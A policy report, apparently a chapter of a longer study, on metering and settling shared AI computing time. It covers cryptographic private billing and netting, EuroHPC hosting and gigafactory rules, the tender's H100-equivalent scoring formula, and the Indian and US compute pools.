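A trustworthy count still shows how much each customer used and when. Electricity suppliers faced this problem with smart meters, which can report usage every half hour. These readings reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use, and privacy concerns delayed the compulsory introduction of the meters in the Netherlands. Suppliers wanted such frequent readings largely so that they could charge more at busy times.

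Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, showed that a supplier can charge by the half hour without seeing any half-hourly reading. The meter gives its readings to the customer, and the customer calculates the bill and proves that it is right. For each reading, the meter signs a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, gives the formula:

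C = gˣhʳ mod p

Here x is the reading and r is a random number that the supplier doesn't know. The other three numbers are public, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The commitment reveals nothing about x, because for every possible reading some value of r would produce the same C. To pass off a different reading as the real one, the customer would first have to work out which power of h equals g, which is impractical when p has 2,048 bits, the length in Microsoft's guide.

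Suppose a meter takes three readings, each billed at a different price. The random numbers here are small to keep the example short, but real ones have hundreds of digits.

| Period | Reading | Price | Charge | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 7 | g⁴⁰h⁷ |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 12 | g¹⁰h¹² |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 5 | g⁵⁰h⁵ |

The supplier sees only the commitments, the meter's signatures and the prices. It raises each commitment to the power of its price and multiplies the results:

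(g⁴⁰h⁷)² × (g¹⁰h¹²)³ × (g⁵⁰h⁵)¹ = g¹⁶⁰h⁵⁵

The customer then sends the bill, 160, and the combined random number, 55. The supplier calculates g¹⁶⁰h⁵⁵ and checks that it equals the combined commitment. To claim a different bill, such as 150, the customer would need a number s for which g¹⁵⁰hˢ gave the same result, and finding s would require solving the problem above, which is impractical.

A customer might also try to leave out an expensive reading. The meter numbers its readings so the supplier can see if one is missing. If the supplier doesn't know how many readings to expect, the meter can sign the final count at the end of the month.

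### Speed and more complicated prices

This method works when the supplier already knows which price applies to which reading, but fails when the price depends on the secret usage, as with a volume discount. Rial and Danezis give the example of a tariff charging 2 for each of the first three units, 5 for each of the next four and 8 for each unit after that, so that nine units cost 42. Revealing which rates applied would also reveal roughly how much the customer had used. The customer must instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

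The proofs are much slower. Using 2,048-bit numbers and one core of a server, Rial and Danezis could check about 28,000 readings a second with the simple method and 11 a second with the general one. Checking a thousand half-hourly readings, or about three weeks of use, took a thirtieth of a second with the simple method and a minute and a half with the general one. The bill and its proof came to 250 kilobytes with the simple method and over 10 megabytes with the general one.

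Speed is not much of an obstacle. A cluster of 1,000 chips with one reading per chip per hour would produce 720,000 readings in a 30-day month. At these speeds, one core could check them in 25 seconds if the prices were fixed in advance, or in about 18 hours under a tariff with volume discounts. A pool could also take one reading per laboratory per hour, which is only 720 a month for each laboratory.

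The meter does little. In Microsoft's version, it stores a 20-byte encryption key and a signing key, and sends out encrypted readings with a signature for each batch. The customer's device decrypts the readings and reconstructs the commitments. Another design, *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010), puts the proof in a separate plug-in component. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later returned to private billing with polynomial commitments, which can commit to a whole formula rather than a single number.

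### What the total still reveals

The supplier learns the total bill and the number of readings, and can sometimes work out the readings from these. In the example, a bill of 160 shows that the second reading was at most 53, since each unit in that period cost 3. If there had been only one reading, the supplier could have found it by dividing the bill by the price.

A supplier that chooses the prices can learn much more. If it had charged 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 for the three periods, the bill would have been 50,010,040, and anyone could read 50, 10 and 40 from its digits. No customer would accept those prices, but a supplier could hide a milder version of this scheme in small differences between ordinary prices. The members of a pool should therefore agree on the tariff in advance and keep the number of different prices small.

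Heavy users have the least protection. A laboratory that reserves a whole cluster for 60 days receives the largest possible bill, which reveals that it held every chip for every hour. Less frequent billing would help laboratories whose use varies, because many different usage patterns could produce the same quarterly total.

A household's electricity meter is on the customer's premises, whereas a pool's operator can see its own chips draw power, even if it can't read the data on them. Those power readings can be enough to tell training from inference, so private billing could hide a laboratory's usage from the other members and from whoever settles the accounts, but not from the operator.

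### Why the meter needs trust

A commitment fixes whatever number the meter supplies. If the meter records 50 units when the customer used 40, the customer can produce a valid proof of the wrong bill. Rial and Danezis assume a tamper-resistant meter, and argue that this adds no new requirement because current plans for smart meters assume it too. Their design keeps the trusted part very small. It takes readings, commits to them and signs, so a public authority could test and certify it once. Prices and billing software can then change without another inspection. Each meter also has its own key, so someone who breaks into one can't forge readings from the rest.

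Even a meter that measures correctly can expose a customer's usage. If the supplier provides the meter and knows how it generates its random numbers, it can open every commitment. Rial and Danezis describe a variant in which the meter signs plain readings and gives them to the customer, who makes the commitments with its own random numbers and proves that they match the signed readings. This prevents the exposure but takes more computation.

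In a compute pool, an enclave like the one in S-FaaS could act as the meter and sign commitments instead of plain figures. Members would then have to agree on who writes and certifies the metering program. The railways solved that problem by jointly paying for the number takers.

### Checking a pool's total in secret

Commitments also let a member check a pool's total without reading its rivals' logs. Suppose three laboratories share a cluster, and the meter publishes a signed commitment to each laboratory's use. Anybody can multiply the three commitments to get a commitment to the total. To open it, the laboratories need to reveal only the sum of their hours and the sum of their random numbers.

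They can calculate such a sum with masks. Each pair of laboratories agrees on a secret number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Here A and B use 3,000, A and C use 500, and B and C use 1,200:

| Laboratory | Hours used | Masks | Figure it announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | +3,000 and +500 | 12,500 |
| B | 8,000 | −3,000 and +1,200 | 6,200 |
| C | 5,000 | −500 and −1,200 | 3,300 |
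| Total | 22,000 | 0 | 22,000 |

The masks cancel, so the announced figures add up to the true total. In practice the masks would be random and very large, so an announced figure would give no hint of the real one. The laboratories do the same with the random numbers in their commitments. If a laboratory lies about its hours, the total no longer opens the combined commitment, so everyone knows something is wrong. Rial and Danezis mention a protocol by Garcia and Jacobs that lets a group of neighbours add up their electricity consumption without disclosing what each household used.

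With only three members, the secrecy is limited. A can subtract its own 9,000 hours from the total and learn that B and C used 13,000 between them. If A and B share their figures, they learn exactly what C used.

### Netting debts that stay secret

Netting requires subtraction as well as addition, and dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference between their values. Among the three laboratories whose debts ran in a circle, A owed B 100 hours, B owed C 80 and C owed A 70. For each debt, the two laboratories involved agree on a commitment that both can open, and send it to the settlement agent. These commitments are D₁, D₂ and D₃, in that order.

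| Laboratory | Agent calculates | Laboratory opens it to | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D₃ ÷ D₁ | −30 | pays 30 |
| B | D₁ ÷ D₂ | 20 | receives 20 |
| C | D₂ ÷ D₃ | 10 | receives 10 |

The agent can now collect A's 30 hours and distribute them without knowing any of the debts. It would have seen the same results if the debts had been 1,100, 1,080 and 1,070 hours. A member, however, could combine its own debts with another member's result to work out a debt between others. If A knows that it owes B 100 hours and learns that B is due 20, it can work out that B owes C 80. The agent should therefore tell each laboratory only its own result and handle the payments itself.

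At the speed Rial and Danezis measured for simple bills, one core would process the commitments for 1,000 debts in a fraction of a second, although the agent would also have to check signatures and each member's opening.

Under this scheme C receives hours from A, which never owed it anything. Some creditors would object because they would rather keep the debtor they chose. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) compares netting through a central body, which replaces the original debts with new ones, with multilateral set-off, which only cancels debts around a circle. In the example, set-off cancels 70 hours from each debt. A still owes B 30 and B still owes C 10, so 40 hours remain to be settled instead of 30, but nobody has a new debtor.

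Set-off is harder to keep secret, because someone has to find the circles of debt and because the cancellation reveals information. B sees both of its debts shrink by 70 hours without reaching zero. If B knows that the circle has three members and that the agent cancelled as much as possible, it can deduce that C owed A exactly 70 hours.

Large networks usually rely on an agent that sees everything. Romania's economy ministry runs a netting service for companies, and began finding circles of debt by computer in January 2020. It netted more than €100 million that month, according to *A novel algorithm for clearing financial obligations between companies* (2020). *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* (2026) applied the ministry's method to a large set of invoices and cancelled €4.1 billion, or 21% of the total. It also reports that small firms stay out of such schemes because revealing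 their trading partners can be risky without strong rules and privacy protection. AI laboratories would have the same worry about revealing whose machines they use.

The Cycles Protocol, a clearing system that Buchman and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to remove that risk. *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs* describes how protected hardware would search the network for debts to cancel and zero-knowledge proofs would show that the resulting balances were correct. If an attacker broke into the hardware, the proofs should still expose a false balance, but the attacker could read every debt in the network.

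## Computing pools funded by states, 2018 to 2026

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, accounts for its shared machines with operators' records and audits instead of cryptographic proofs. European governments created it in 2018 to buy supercomputers together. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* puts its budget at €8.2 billion. According to BetaKit, by October 2026 its network had 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", which combine AI computing with support for the companies and researchers who use it.

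EuroHPC owns all or part of each supercomputer, but a national computing centre, called the hosting entity, houses it, runs it and meters its use. The centre's own government usually holds a large share of the machine's time, so the centre meters a resource that its own country uses.

### Dividing a supercomputer's time

Funders are repaid in access time. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range supercomputers, gives the Union a share of that time in proportion to what it pays towards buying and running the machine, up to 35%. The hosting state pays the rest of the cost and gets the rest of the time.

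Several states can also host a machine together. The draft lists Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro as joint funders of one. The states in such a group agree how to divide their time on the machine and tell EuroHPC the result. The draft doesn't require the split to match what each state paid, so a richer state could let a poorer one have more time than it paid for.

EuroHPC's governing board decides who may use the Union's share, and each state allocates its share through its own process. Researchers and companies apply for the Union's time through calls for anything from small tests to very large projects, as IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* explains. If EuroHPC sells this time for commercial use, the fees go into its own budget. The funders have nothing to settle among themselves as long as each gets its percentage.

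### What the 2022 agreement counts

Clause II.11.1 of the draft requires the host to collect and store data on access time and use "in a traceable and auditable way" and to report it regularly. EuroHPC may audit the data. The clause does not specify a unit for measuring access time. The annexes count capacity in core-hours but give no weighting for GPUs, which is a serious gap for a machine that does most of its AI work on GPUs.

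On a machine with 200,000 cores, a 30-day month has 144 million core-hours. If the machine is available 97% of the time, the draft's target after the first three months, and the Union holds 35%, its share is:

144 million × 0.97 × 0.35 ≈ 48.9 million core-hours

The Union's share is a percentage of the available time, so every funder loses hours in proportion when the machine is down. If the host warns users at least a week ahead, maintenance counts as scheduled, and the host leaves it out of its calculation of unavailable time. Two days of announced maintenance would remove 6.7% of the hours in a 30-day month without lowering the host's availability score. The performance targets limit unscheduled outages to seven days a year but set no similar limit on planned maintenance of the supercomputer itself.

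The machine can also slow down. The host must run benchmarks regularly and reach at least 90% of the performance measured at installation. A core-hour could therefore deliver a tenth less computing before the host missed the target, and the accounts would still show the same number of hours for the Union.

Neither the access clauses nor the annexes let a funder carry unused hours forward. Idle processor time cannot be stored, so if the Union used less than its share in June and more in July, the extra hours in July would have to come from the states. EuroHPC and the host instead share responsibility for keeping monthly use above 75% of core-hours, excluding downtime. If use were exactly 75% and the Union's users used the machine as heavily as everyone else, they would consume 36.7 million of their 48.9 million hours. The host also needs figures on queued jobs, so that the parties can tell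 whether low use comes from a lack of demand or a badly configured queue.

The Union reimburses the host's running costs at a set price for each operating hour allocated to EuroHPC, whether or not the hour is used, up to an agreed ceiling. This gives the host a steady income even when the Union's users are slow to send jobs.

### Reports, audits and penalties

Each quarter, the host sends EuroHPC two reports with monthly figures, one on performance against the targets and one on use. By 31 March each year, it also submits an audit report on the previous year's access time and another on running costs. EuroHPC can inspect the site with seven days' notice, and the EU's Court of Auditors and anti-fraud office can make their own checks.

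The reports include the number of jobs each user submitted, the average number of cores per job and any commercial use of the machine. Most academic users would probably not mind sharing this, but an AI developer might. The draft requires EuroHPC and the host to keep audit material confidential, which protects it from a developer's rivals, but the operator and the funders' auditors can still see it.

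An audit of hours can also miss unfair treatment. If the host's national users waited an hour in the queue and the Union's users waited two days, both groups could still receive their full shares by the end of the month. The draft requires the same quality of service for all users, but its reports list average waiting times by queue. Auditors would therefore see the difference only if the two groups used separate queues or if the auditors examined individual jobs.

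For serious or repeated breaches, EuroHPC can claim damages:

damages = 0.20 × cost of one computational hour × hours of breach

The draft leaves the definition of a computational hour to a separate grant agreement, and damages cannot be calculated until the parties settle it. If the unit is an hour of the whole machine, at €2,000, a breach of 100 hours costs the host €40,000. If it is an hour on one of the 200,000 cores, at one cent, the same breach costs 20 cents. Damages cannot exceed €1 million a year under either definition.

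The parties try to resolve disputes amicably and can then go to the EU's courts. EuroHPC has updated its contracts since 2022. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) approved two model agreements for AI factories, one for new supercomputers and one for upgrades to existing ones. The board must approve any departure from them for a new host.

### Time in proportion to capital

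*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) extended the scheme to much larger facilities, called "AI gigafactories", which are meant to train and run very large AI models. It took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). According to the regulation, the next generation of models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have.

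A consortium, which can include private companies, builds and runs each gigafactory. Under Article 12b, the Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match that amount. The consortium covers the remaining investment and all running costs. The Union can promise to buy access time worth up to the same 17% instead of paying towards the equipment.

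Paragraph 13 gives the Union and the states access time in direct proportion to their capital contributions, or to their guaranteed purchases. If they pay towards the equipment, the calculation is:

hours per year = accelerators × 8,760 × capital paid ÷ total capital

A hypothetical gigafactory has 40,000 accelerators and €1,200 million of computing equipment. The Union pays €200 million, and two states together match that with €120 million and €80 million.

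| Funder | Capital paid | Share of time | Accelerator-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | €200m | 16.7% | 58.4 million |
| First state | €120m | 10.0% | 35.0 million |
| Second state | €80m | 6.7% | 23.4 million |
| Consortium | €800m | 66.7% | 233.6 million |
| Total | €1,200m | 100% | 350.4 million |

These figures assume that the chips are always available. At 97% availability, the first state would get 34 million hours a year. Over five years without downtime, its €120 million would buy 175 million hours at about €0.68 each.

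That price is low partly because the consortium pays to run the machine. If the accelerators were H100s at full power, the first state's hours would use about 24.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. The consortium would have to recover that cost from its commercial customers or accept a lower profit. Under the 2022 draft, by contrast, the Union paid towards both the equipment and its operation.

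The advantage of this rule is that nobody needs to rate the chips, because each funder gets a percentage of the same facility, whatever an hour on it is worth. The rule stops working if the facility has several kinds of chip, because 10% of the hours could mean 10% of the hours on each kind or a larger number of hours on the oldest. The hosting agreement would have to specify which.

When an AI factory expands into a gigafactory, the public money already spent on it counts towards the Union's and states' contributions. A euro spent on chips three years ago bought less computing than a euro spent today, but both count equally. Funders of the original machine therefore gain at the expense of those who pay for the expansion, unless the contract discounts the older equipment.

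Payments to a gigafactory also determine the states' votes on decisions about its public governance body, which represents the public funders. These decisions need at least 75% of all votes, with absent members' votes included in the total. In the example, the first state would have 60% of the states' votes and the second 40%. Unlike members of Intelsat, whose votes depended on use, the states could not gain votes by running unnecessary jobs.

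### An audit of part of the machine

Paragraph 17 leaves the accounting arrangements to each gigafactory's hosting agreement. EuroHPC's 2026 tender specifies the unit and the prices. The regulation itself requires the host to submit an audit report and data on the previous year's use of the Union's computing time by 31 January. The 2022 draft set this deadline two months later.

In the example, the Union's time is a sixth of the total. A report on that sixth would show whether the Union's users received their 58.4 million hours, but not whether the host had promised other customers more hours than the machine could supply. To check that, an auditor would need the accounts for all 350.4 million hours, including the consortium's commercial sales.

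Each state that funds a gigafactory signs a separate agreement with EuroHPC that sets its access time, the schedule for using it, the conditions of payment, and the reporting and audit requirements. One state could therefore ask for hourly usage data while another accepted an annual total. Using the same records would be simpler for everyone, especially since a mistake in one account may mean that another is wrong too.

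The regulation gives the Union powers of scrutiny to protect its strategic interests, and requires the public governance body's approval for access agreements with non-EU entities that might threaten those interests. To judge such an agreement, the body would need to know who the customer is and probably roughly what it intends to do. The hosting agreement will have to limit who else sees this information.

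### Donated hours and uneven use

Member states can give EuroHPC some of their time on supercomputers, AI factories or gigafactories. Under paragraph 10, this time becomes part of the Union's share, and EuroHPC must use it mainly for research and innovation by start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. The donation does not count as a state contribution. Paragraph 9 has a similar rule for national machines that join EuroHPC's network.

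If the first state in the example gives away 5 million hours, its balance falls from 35 million to 30 million and the Union's rises from 58.4 million to 63.4 million. The state's capital contribution and votes stay the same, and it earns no right to hours on another country's machine, whereas an air force in ATARES would get credit for a similar favour.

Donated computing time does not count toward a state's contribution to EuroHPC, probably because the states must match the Union's contribution, which can reach €4.12 billion. If donated time counted, a state could offer hours it did not need instead of money, and EuroHPC would have to put a price on them. However, states have little incentive to donate during a shortage, when start-ups most need the time. The regulation makes donations voluntary and covers only time that is available and not already committed.

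EuroHPC can also hold competitions to select European projects that build advanced open AI models, and give the selected projects Union time free of charge. States may add hours for these projects, again without credit.

The Union's time is free for public bodies, for certain EU-funded industrial research and for innovation by smaller companies. With no price to limit demand, one group of users could use most of the time. Paragraph 16 therefore requires the governing board to monitor how the time is divided among types of users and to correct any "significant imbalance" between their shares and their demand.

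Suppose smaller companies ask for 30 million of the Union's 58.4 million hours and receive 10 million, while universities ask for 30 million and receive them all. The board could reserve more of the next year's hours for companies, but it would need a record of requests as well as use. Applicants can easily inflate their requests, and a group that asked for twice what it needed would look badly served even if it had received enough.

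The regulation does not define a significant imbalance or set a remedy. The paragraph also has a drafting problem, because it refers to the types of user in point (a) of the previous paragraph, but that point lists users by location, either in an EU country or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. Point (b) lists public bodies, industry and smaller companies. Read literally, the rule is about the balance between EU users and users from associated countries, although the board probably has to monitor the balance among the groups in point (b) too.

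### Turning leftover value into hours

When the Union helps pay for the equipment, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the gigafactory for at least five years. If ownership then passes to the consortium, paragraph 12 converts the equipment's residual value into access time for the Union. Under the 2022 draft, if ownership was transferred early, the host repaid the value of EuroHPC's share in money, after writing the equipment off evenly over five years.

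The new rule spares the consortium a large cash payment, but the parties must agree on the value of the equipment and the price of an hour. If they used the 2022 draft's five-year method, the equipment would be worth nothing at the earliest date of transfer and the Union would get no extra hours. If they wrote it off over eight years, the Union's €200 million would still be worth €75 million after five. That would buy 50 million accelerator-hours at €1.50 an hour, or about ten months of the Union's former share, and 100 million at €0.75.

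The consortium would want a low value and a high hourly price, and the Union would want the opposite, so they should settle both formulas before the chips arrive. They also need to decide whether the Union receives its hours on the old chips or on their replacements. If they scrap the equipment, the consortium pays to dismantle it.

### Canada joins in October 2026

Canada became EuroHPC's 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit in Montréal. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) describes access to EuroHPC's computing and to joint research projects. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) promises researchers, innovators and businesses access to JUPITER, a German supercomputer. Clubic reports that JUPITER ranks fifth in the world and Canada's fastest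 machine ranks 95th.

Canadians will have to apply for computing time. Neither BetaKit nor Clubic reports an entry fee or a guaranteed number of hours. According to Clubic, Canada pays €99.3 million over four years to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that helps to fund EuroHPC. The payment covers Canada's participation in the whole programme, so it can't be converted into a price per hour.

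On these terms, Canada has gained a right to compete for the Union's share, and how much it receives will depend on the quality of its applications. Canada won't owe anybody for the hours Canadians win, and it has no unused balance to claim if they win few. The same should apply to gigafactories, because the 2026 regulation opens the Union's time to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, as Canada has been since 2024. A gigafactory itself must be in an EU member state.

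Canada is also building a public AI supercomputer under a programme worth 890 million Canadian dollars. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that Canada was open to adding the machine to the European network. Adding it would require new terms, because the regulation's rules on donated time mention only EU member states. If Canada wanted European hours in return for its own, EuroHPC would also need an exchange rate between machines, which it has not needed so far because it uses percentage shares.

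### India subsidises the hourly price

India's government has formed a computing pool without buying most of the chips. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years, for computing and other AI programmes. Private companies bid to supply GPU time. The lowest bid for each type of chip set the price, and other companies had to match it to join. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

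By late 2025 the Indian government reported about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme and an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. If the subsidy was the full 40%, the price before it was ₹108, of which the state paid ₹43. At that rate, supporting 35 million hours a year, the first state's share in the European example, would cost the government about ₹1.5 billion (roughly €15 million), and users would pay another ₹2.3 billion. The European state spends €24 million a year if it spreads its capital over five years, but its users need not pay. The comparison is only rough, because the averages also cover different kinds of chip.

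The subsidy lets the government stop or change course without being left with old equipment. But it gives the government no lasting claim on the machines, which the suppliers could move to better-paying customers once their commitments end.

It also makes metering more important than it is at EuroHPC, because every recorded hour costs the government money. A user has reason to dispute a bill for hours it didn't receive, since it pays at least part of the price. But a dishonest supplier and user could agree to report 1,000 hours that were never used. At ₹108 an hour, the supplier would refund the user's ₹65,000 and they would split the government's ₹43,000. The government can prevent this only by checking usage data from the machines as well as the invoices both sides have approved.

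### Donated computing in the United States

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including companies. By the second half of 2025 it had 14 agencies and 28 outside partners. Researchers apply for resources and do not pay for them. Some of the computing comes from machines that also serve ACCESS, including Delta and Jetstream2, and some comes from companies. At the launch, Nvidia pledged contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

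Donors may give time on federal machines in GPU-hours or node-hours, while cloud companies give credits in dollars that buy computing at their own prices. If a company charged $6.88 per GPU-hour, as Amazon did in July 2026, $20 million in credits would buy 2.9 million hours. If it normally gave large customers a 50% discount, they would pay only $10 million for the same hours. The stated value of donated cloud computing therefore depends on a price that the donor sets.

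This works for NAIRR because donors don't receive shares or credits. It needs to track what each research project has used and what remains of each donation, but it doesn't need to compare Nvidia's contribution with Microsoft's. But donors can decline to renew, and a university that has built its software around one company's cloud would then have to pay for it or move. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million. That money was for running the resource, so NAIRR would still depend on agencies and companies for most of its computing.

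## The unit and price formula of the EU's AI gigafactories, 2026

For the AI gigafactories, EuroHPC chose to buy computing by the hour from up to seven suppliers with different chips, so it had to decide how much an hour on each chip is worth. It had not needed to do this for its supercomputers, because each funder received a percentage of a single machine.

The rules are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, published on 30 July 2026. The buyers are the EU and 18 member states, which are listed in Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. EuroHPC signs the contracts on their behalf. The tender has two parts, called lots, for gigafactories of different sizes.

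| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories wanted | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU purchases at first, per gigafactory | €100m | €200m |
| EU purchases after expansion, per gigafactory | up to €400m more | up to €800m more |

The states must at least match these sums. Only the EU's first €1 billion is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on its budget from 2028. Under the regulation's 17% limit, a Lot 2 consortium needs computing equipment worth about €1.18 billion to receive the full €200 million from the EU.

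Bids for Lot 2 were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to complete their budget procedures. In July, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for choosing the winners, which now looks hard to meet for Lot 1. The prices in the examples below are therefore hypothetical.

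### What the public buyers pay for

The tender divides services into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert users access to the machines, with software to schedule jobs. Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building and training models. Layer 3 offers finished models and services such as translation, mainly for public administrations and smaller companies.

In the first contracts, Lot 1 buyers divide their hours equally between layers 2 and 3, and Lot 2 buyers take 60% in layer 2 and 40% in layer 3. They can change the mix by up to 10% at first and more freely in later contracts. Buyers take layer 1 hours from their layer 2 allocation and pay the layer 2 price for them, so they save nothing when a laboratory brings all its own software.

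The tender also prices layer 3 by the chip-hour rather than by the token. If the consortium's software serves a model inefficiently, the public buyers get fewer answers for each hour they pay for. A price per token would put that risk on the consortium.

Under this off-take arrangement, the buyers promise in advance to buy part of the gigafactory's output at an agreed price. They pay nothing during construction, which can take up to 18 months, and then make regular payments for five years. The promise helps a consortium raise the rest of the money for a project that EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

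Before the launch, EuroHPC JU planned to let each consortium choose between off-take and an upfront payment towards its equipment. Off-take payments would have totalled more, to compensate the consortium for waiting. The final tender offers only off-take, and the limit of 17% still applies. Twenty quarterly payments of €10 million total €200 million, but at a capital cost of 10% a year they are worth about €157 million on the day the service starts. A consortium can recover the difference by charging more per hour, but the buyers then get fewer hours.

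Lockwood, a supercomputing commentator, thought the plans looked more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded public resource. Under the final scheme, a government would be subsidising the owner, rather than buying as an ordinary customer, if it paid more than a competitive rate or bought hours its researchers didn't use.

### The framework contract

EuroHPC will sign a framework contract with each winner, setting general terms and including a service level agreement. A specific contract will then set the budget and services for each purchase. Bidders accept the model versions of both contracts when they submit a tender.

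EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of non-binding slides from June, summarises the framework contract. The contract lasts 78 months, enough for 18 months of construction and five years of service. The EU and the states together can spend up to €1 billion under a Lot 1 contract and €2 billion under a Lot 2 contract. The consortium can claim payment each quarter for the services it has delivered. EU courts decide disputes.

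The summary does not specify how the parties will meter the hours, what happens to unused time, what the consortium owes for service failures or how anyone will audit the usage records. The 2026 regulation does require a yearly audit report on the Union's time, but an auditor would still need to know whether an hour counts as "delivered" when the consortium holds the chips ready or only when it runs a job on them. If the buyers reserve €20 million of time in a quarter and use 60% of it, they owe €20 million under the first definition and €12 million under the second.

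The buyers may resell their time. A state with surplus hours could sell them to a company, for example, but it would have to sell at the market price, which by the fifth year could be far below what the state had agreed to pay.

### Calculating a chip's score

The tender's unit is the H100-equivalent. Each type of chip has an index score, and a consortium multiplies the number of chips by that score to find the size of its gigafactory. To reach the initial minimum of 40,000 H100-equivalents, a Lot 2 consortium needs 12,500 chips if it uses Nvidia's B200, which scores 3.20, or 5,510 if it uses Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which scores 7.26.

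Annex 6 of the tender explains the calculation. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory and then calculate with them, and either step can hold it back. The formula therefore combines two speeds:

combined speed = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ memory limit + 1 ÷ arithmetic speed)

memory limit = operations per byte × memory bandwidth ÷ 0.001

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its main memory each second. The combined speed is always lower than either of the other two, and is half of each when they are equal.

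The annex repeats the calculation for seven number formats, because chips work faster with shorter, less exact numbers. It assumes 0.125 operations per byte for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. It then multiplies each combined speed by a fixed weight and adds the results.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic speeds below are in trillions of operations a second and exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

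| Number format | Total weight | Memory limit | Arithmetic speed | Combined speed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 419 | 67 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 16-bit (two formats) | 35% | 838 | 989 | 453 | 158.7 |
| 8-bit (two formats) | 37.5% | 1,675 | 1,979 | 907 | 340.2 |
| 4-bit (two formats) | 22.5% | 3,350 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 501.8 |

The tender sets the H100's total at 501.08, which is almost the same. Dividing another chip's total by 501.08 gives its index score.

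The formula divides by 0.001, which makes the memory limit a thousand times higher. The annex's explanation suggests multiplying instead, because it calls 0.001 an efficiency factor and says that only about 0.1% of memory bandwidth contributes to sustained speed. Multiplying would make the limit a thousand times lower, and only division gives the H100 a total near 501. Division also makes more sense because a chip can reuse a number many times before fetching another.

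A more serious problem is that the annex requires bidders to report the speeds a chip can sustain when hot, not brief peaks, yet the H100's baseline matches the peak speeds on its data sheet. Suppose a bidder offered a chip identical to the H100 but missing from the tender's list, and reported that it could sustain 70% of its peak arithmetic speed. The chip would score about 0.84, but it would score 1.00 if the bidder ignored the instructions and copied the data sheet.

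### Why the B300 scores below the B200

Nvidia's B300 is newer than the B200, has more memory and is about 50% faster at 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. But it scores 3.02 in the tender, below the B200's 3.20.

The likely reason is the B300's slow arithmetic with 8-bit integers (whole numbers). Nvidia's specifications list about 4,500 trillion of these operations a second for the B200 and under 200 trillion for the B300. The tender gives 8-bit integers a weight of 18.75% and 4-bit floating-point numbers 11.25%. On Nvidia's figures, the B300 loses about 0.73 points on 8-bit integers and gains only about 0.18 from its faster 4-bit arithmetic.

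That would put the B300 at about 2.7, lower than its official score. EuroHPC may have given it some credit for doing integer work in another way, since the annex allows bidders to report an effective speed for a format that a chip doesn't support directly. Bidders can't tell whether it did, because the tender lists the scores of common chips without the speeds used to calculate them.

A B300 would be worse for a laboratory that relies on 8-bit integers but could be much better for one that runs models in the 4-bit floating-point format, so the fixed weights can't suit both.

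The GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips of the same generation as the B300, scores 4.55 per chip in the tender, 51% more than a single B300. The equivalent rack for the B200 generation scores only about 7% more per chip than a single B200. The formula has no term for the links between chips, so the GB300 rack's extra points must come from the speeds or bandwidth that EuroHPC entered.

The difference could affect who wins. A Lot 2 consortium with 15,000 single B300s would have 45,300 H100-equivalents and earn 8.5 of the 25 points for initial size. With the same number of chips in GB300 racks, it would have 68,250 and earn 23.8. EuroHPC should publish the inputs, especially since bidders must accept the method and can't challenge it later.

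Scores may also affect how much money each country receives. If a project has one full-scale site and a smaller one in another country, the EU splits its purchases between them in proportion to the number of "comparable" accelerators at each. Sites with 40,000 and 10,000 comparable accelerators would receive €160 million and €40 million of a €200 million purchase. If comparability is based on the index, a change in one chip's score could change this split.

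### Scoring what a cluster delivers

The formula leaves out memory capacity, links between chips, software and breakdowns. Li and colleagues propose a unit of deliverable capacity, the D-PIN SCU, that corrects a chip's score for some of these factors using measurements from the running machine.

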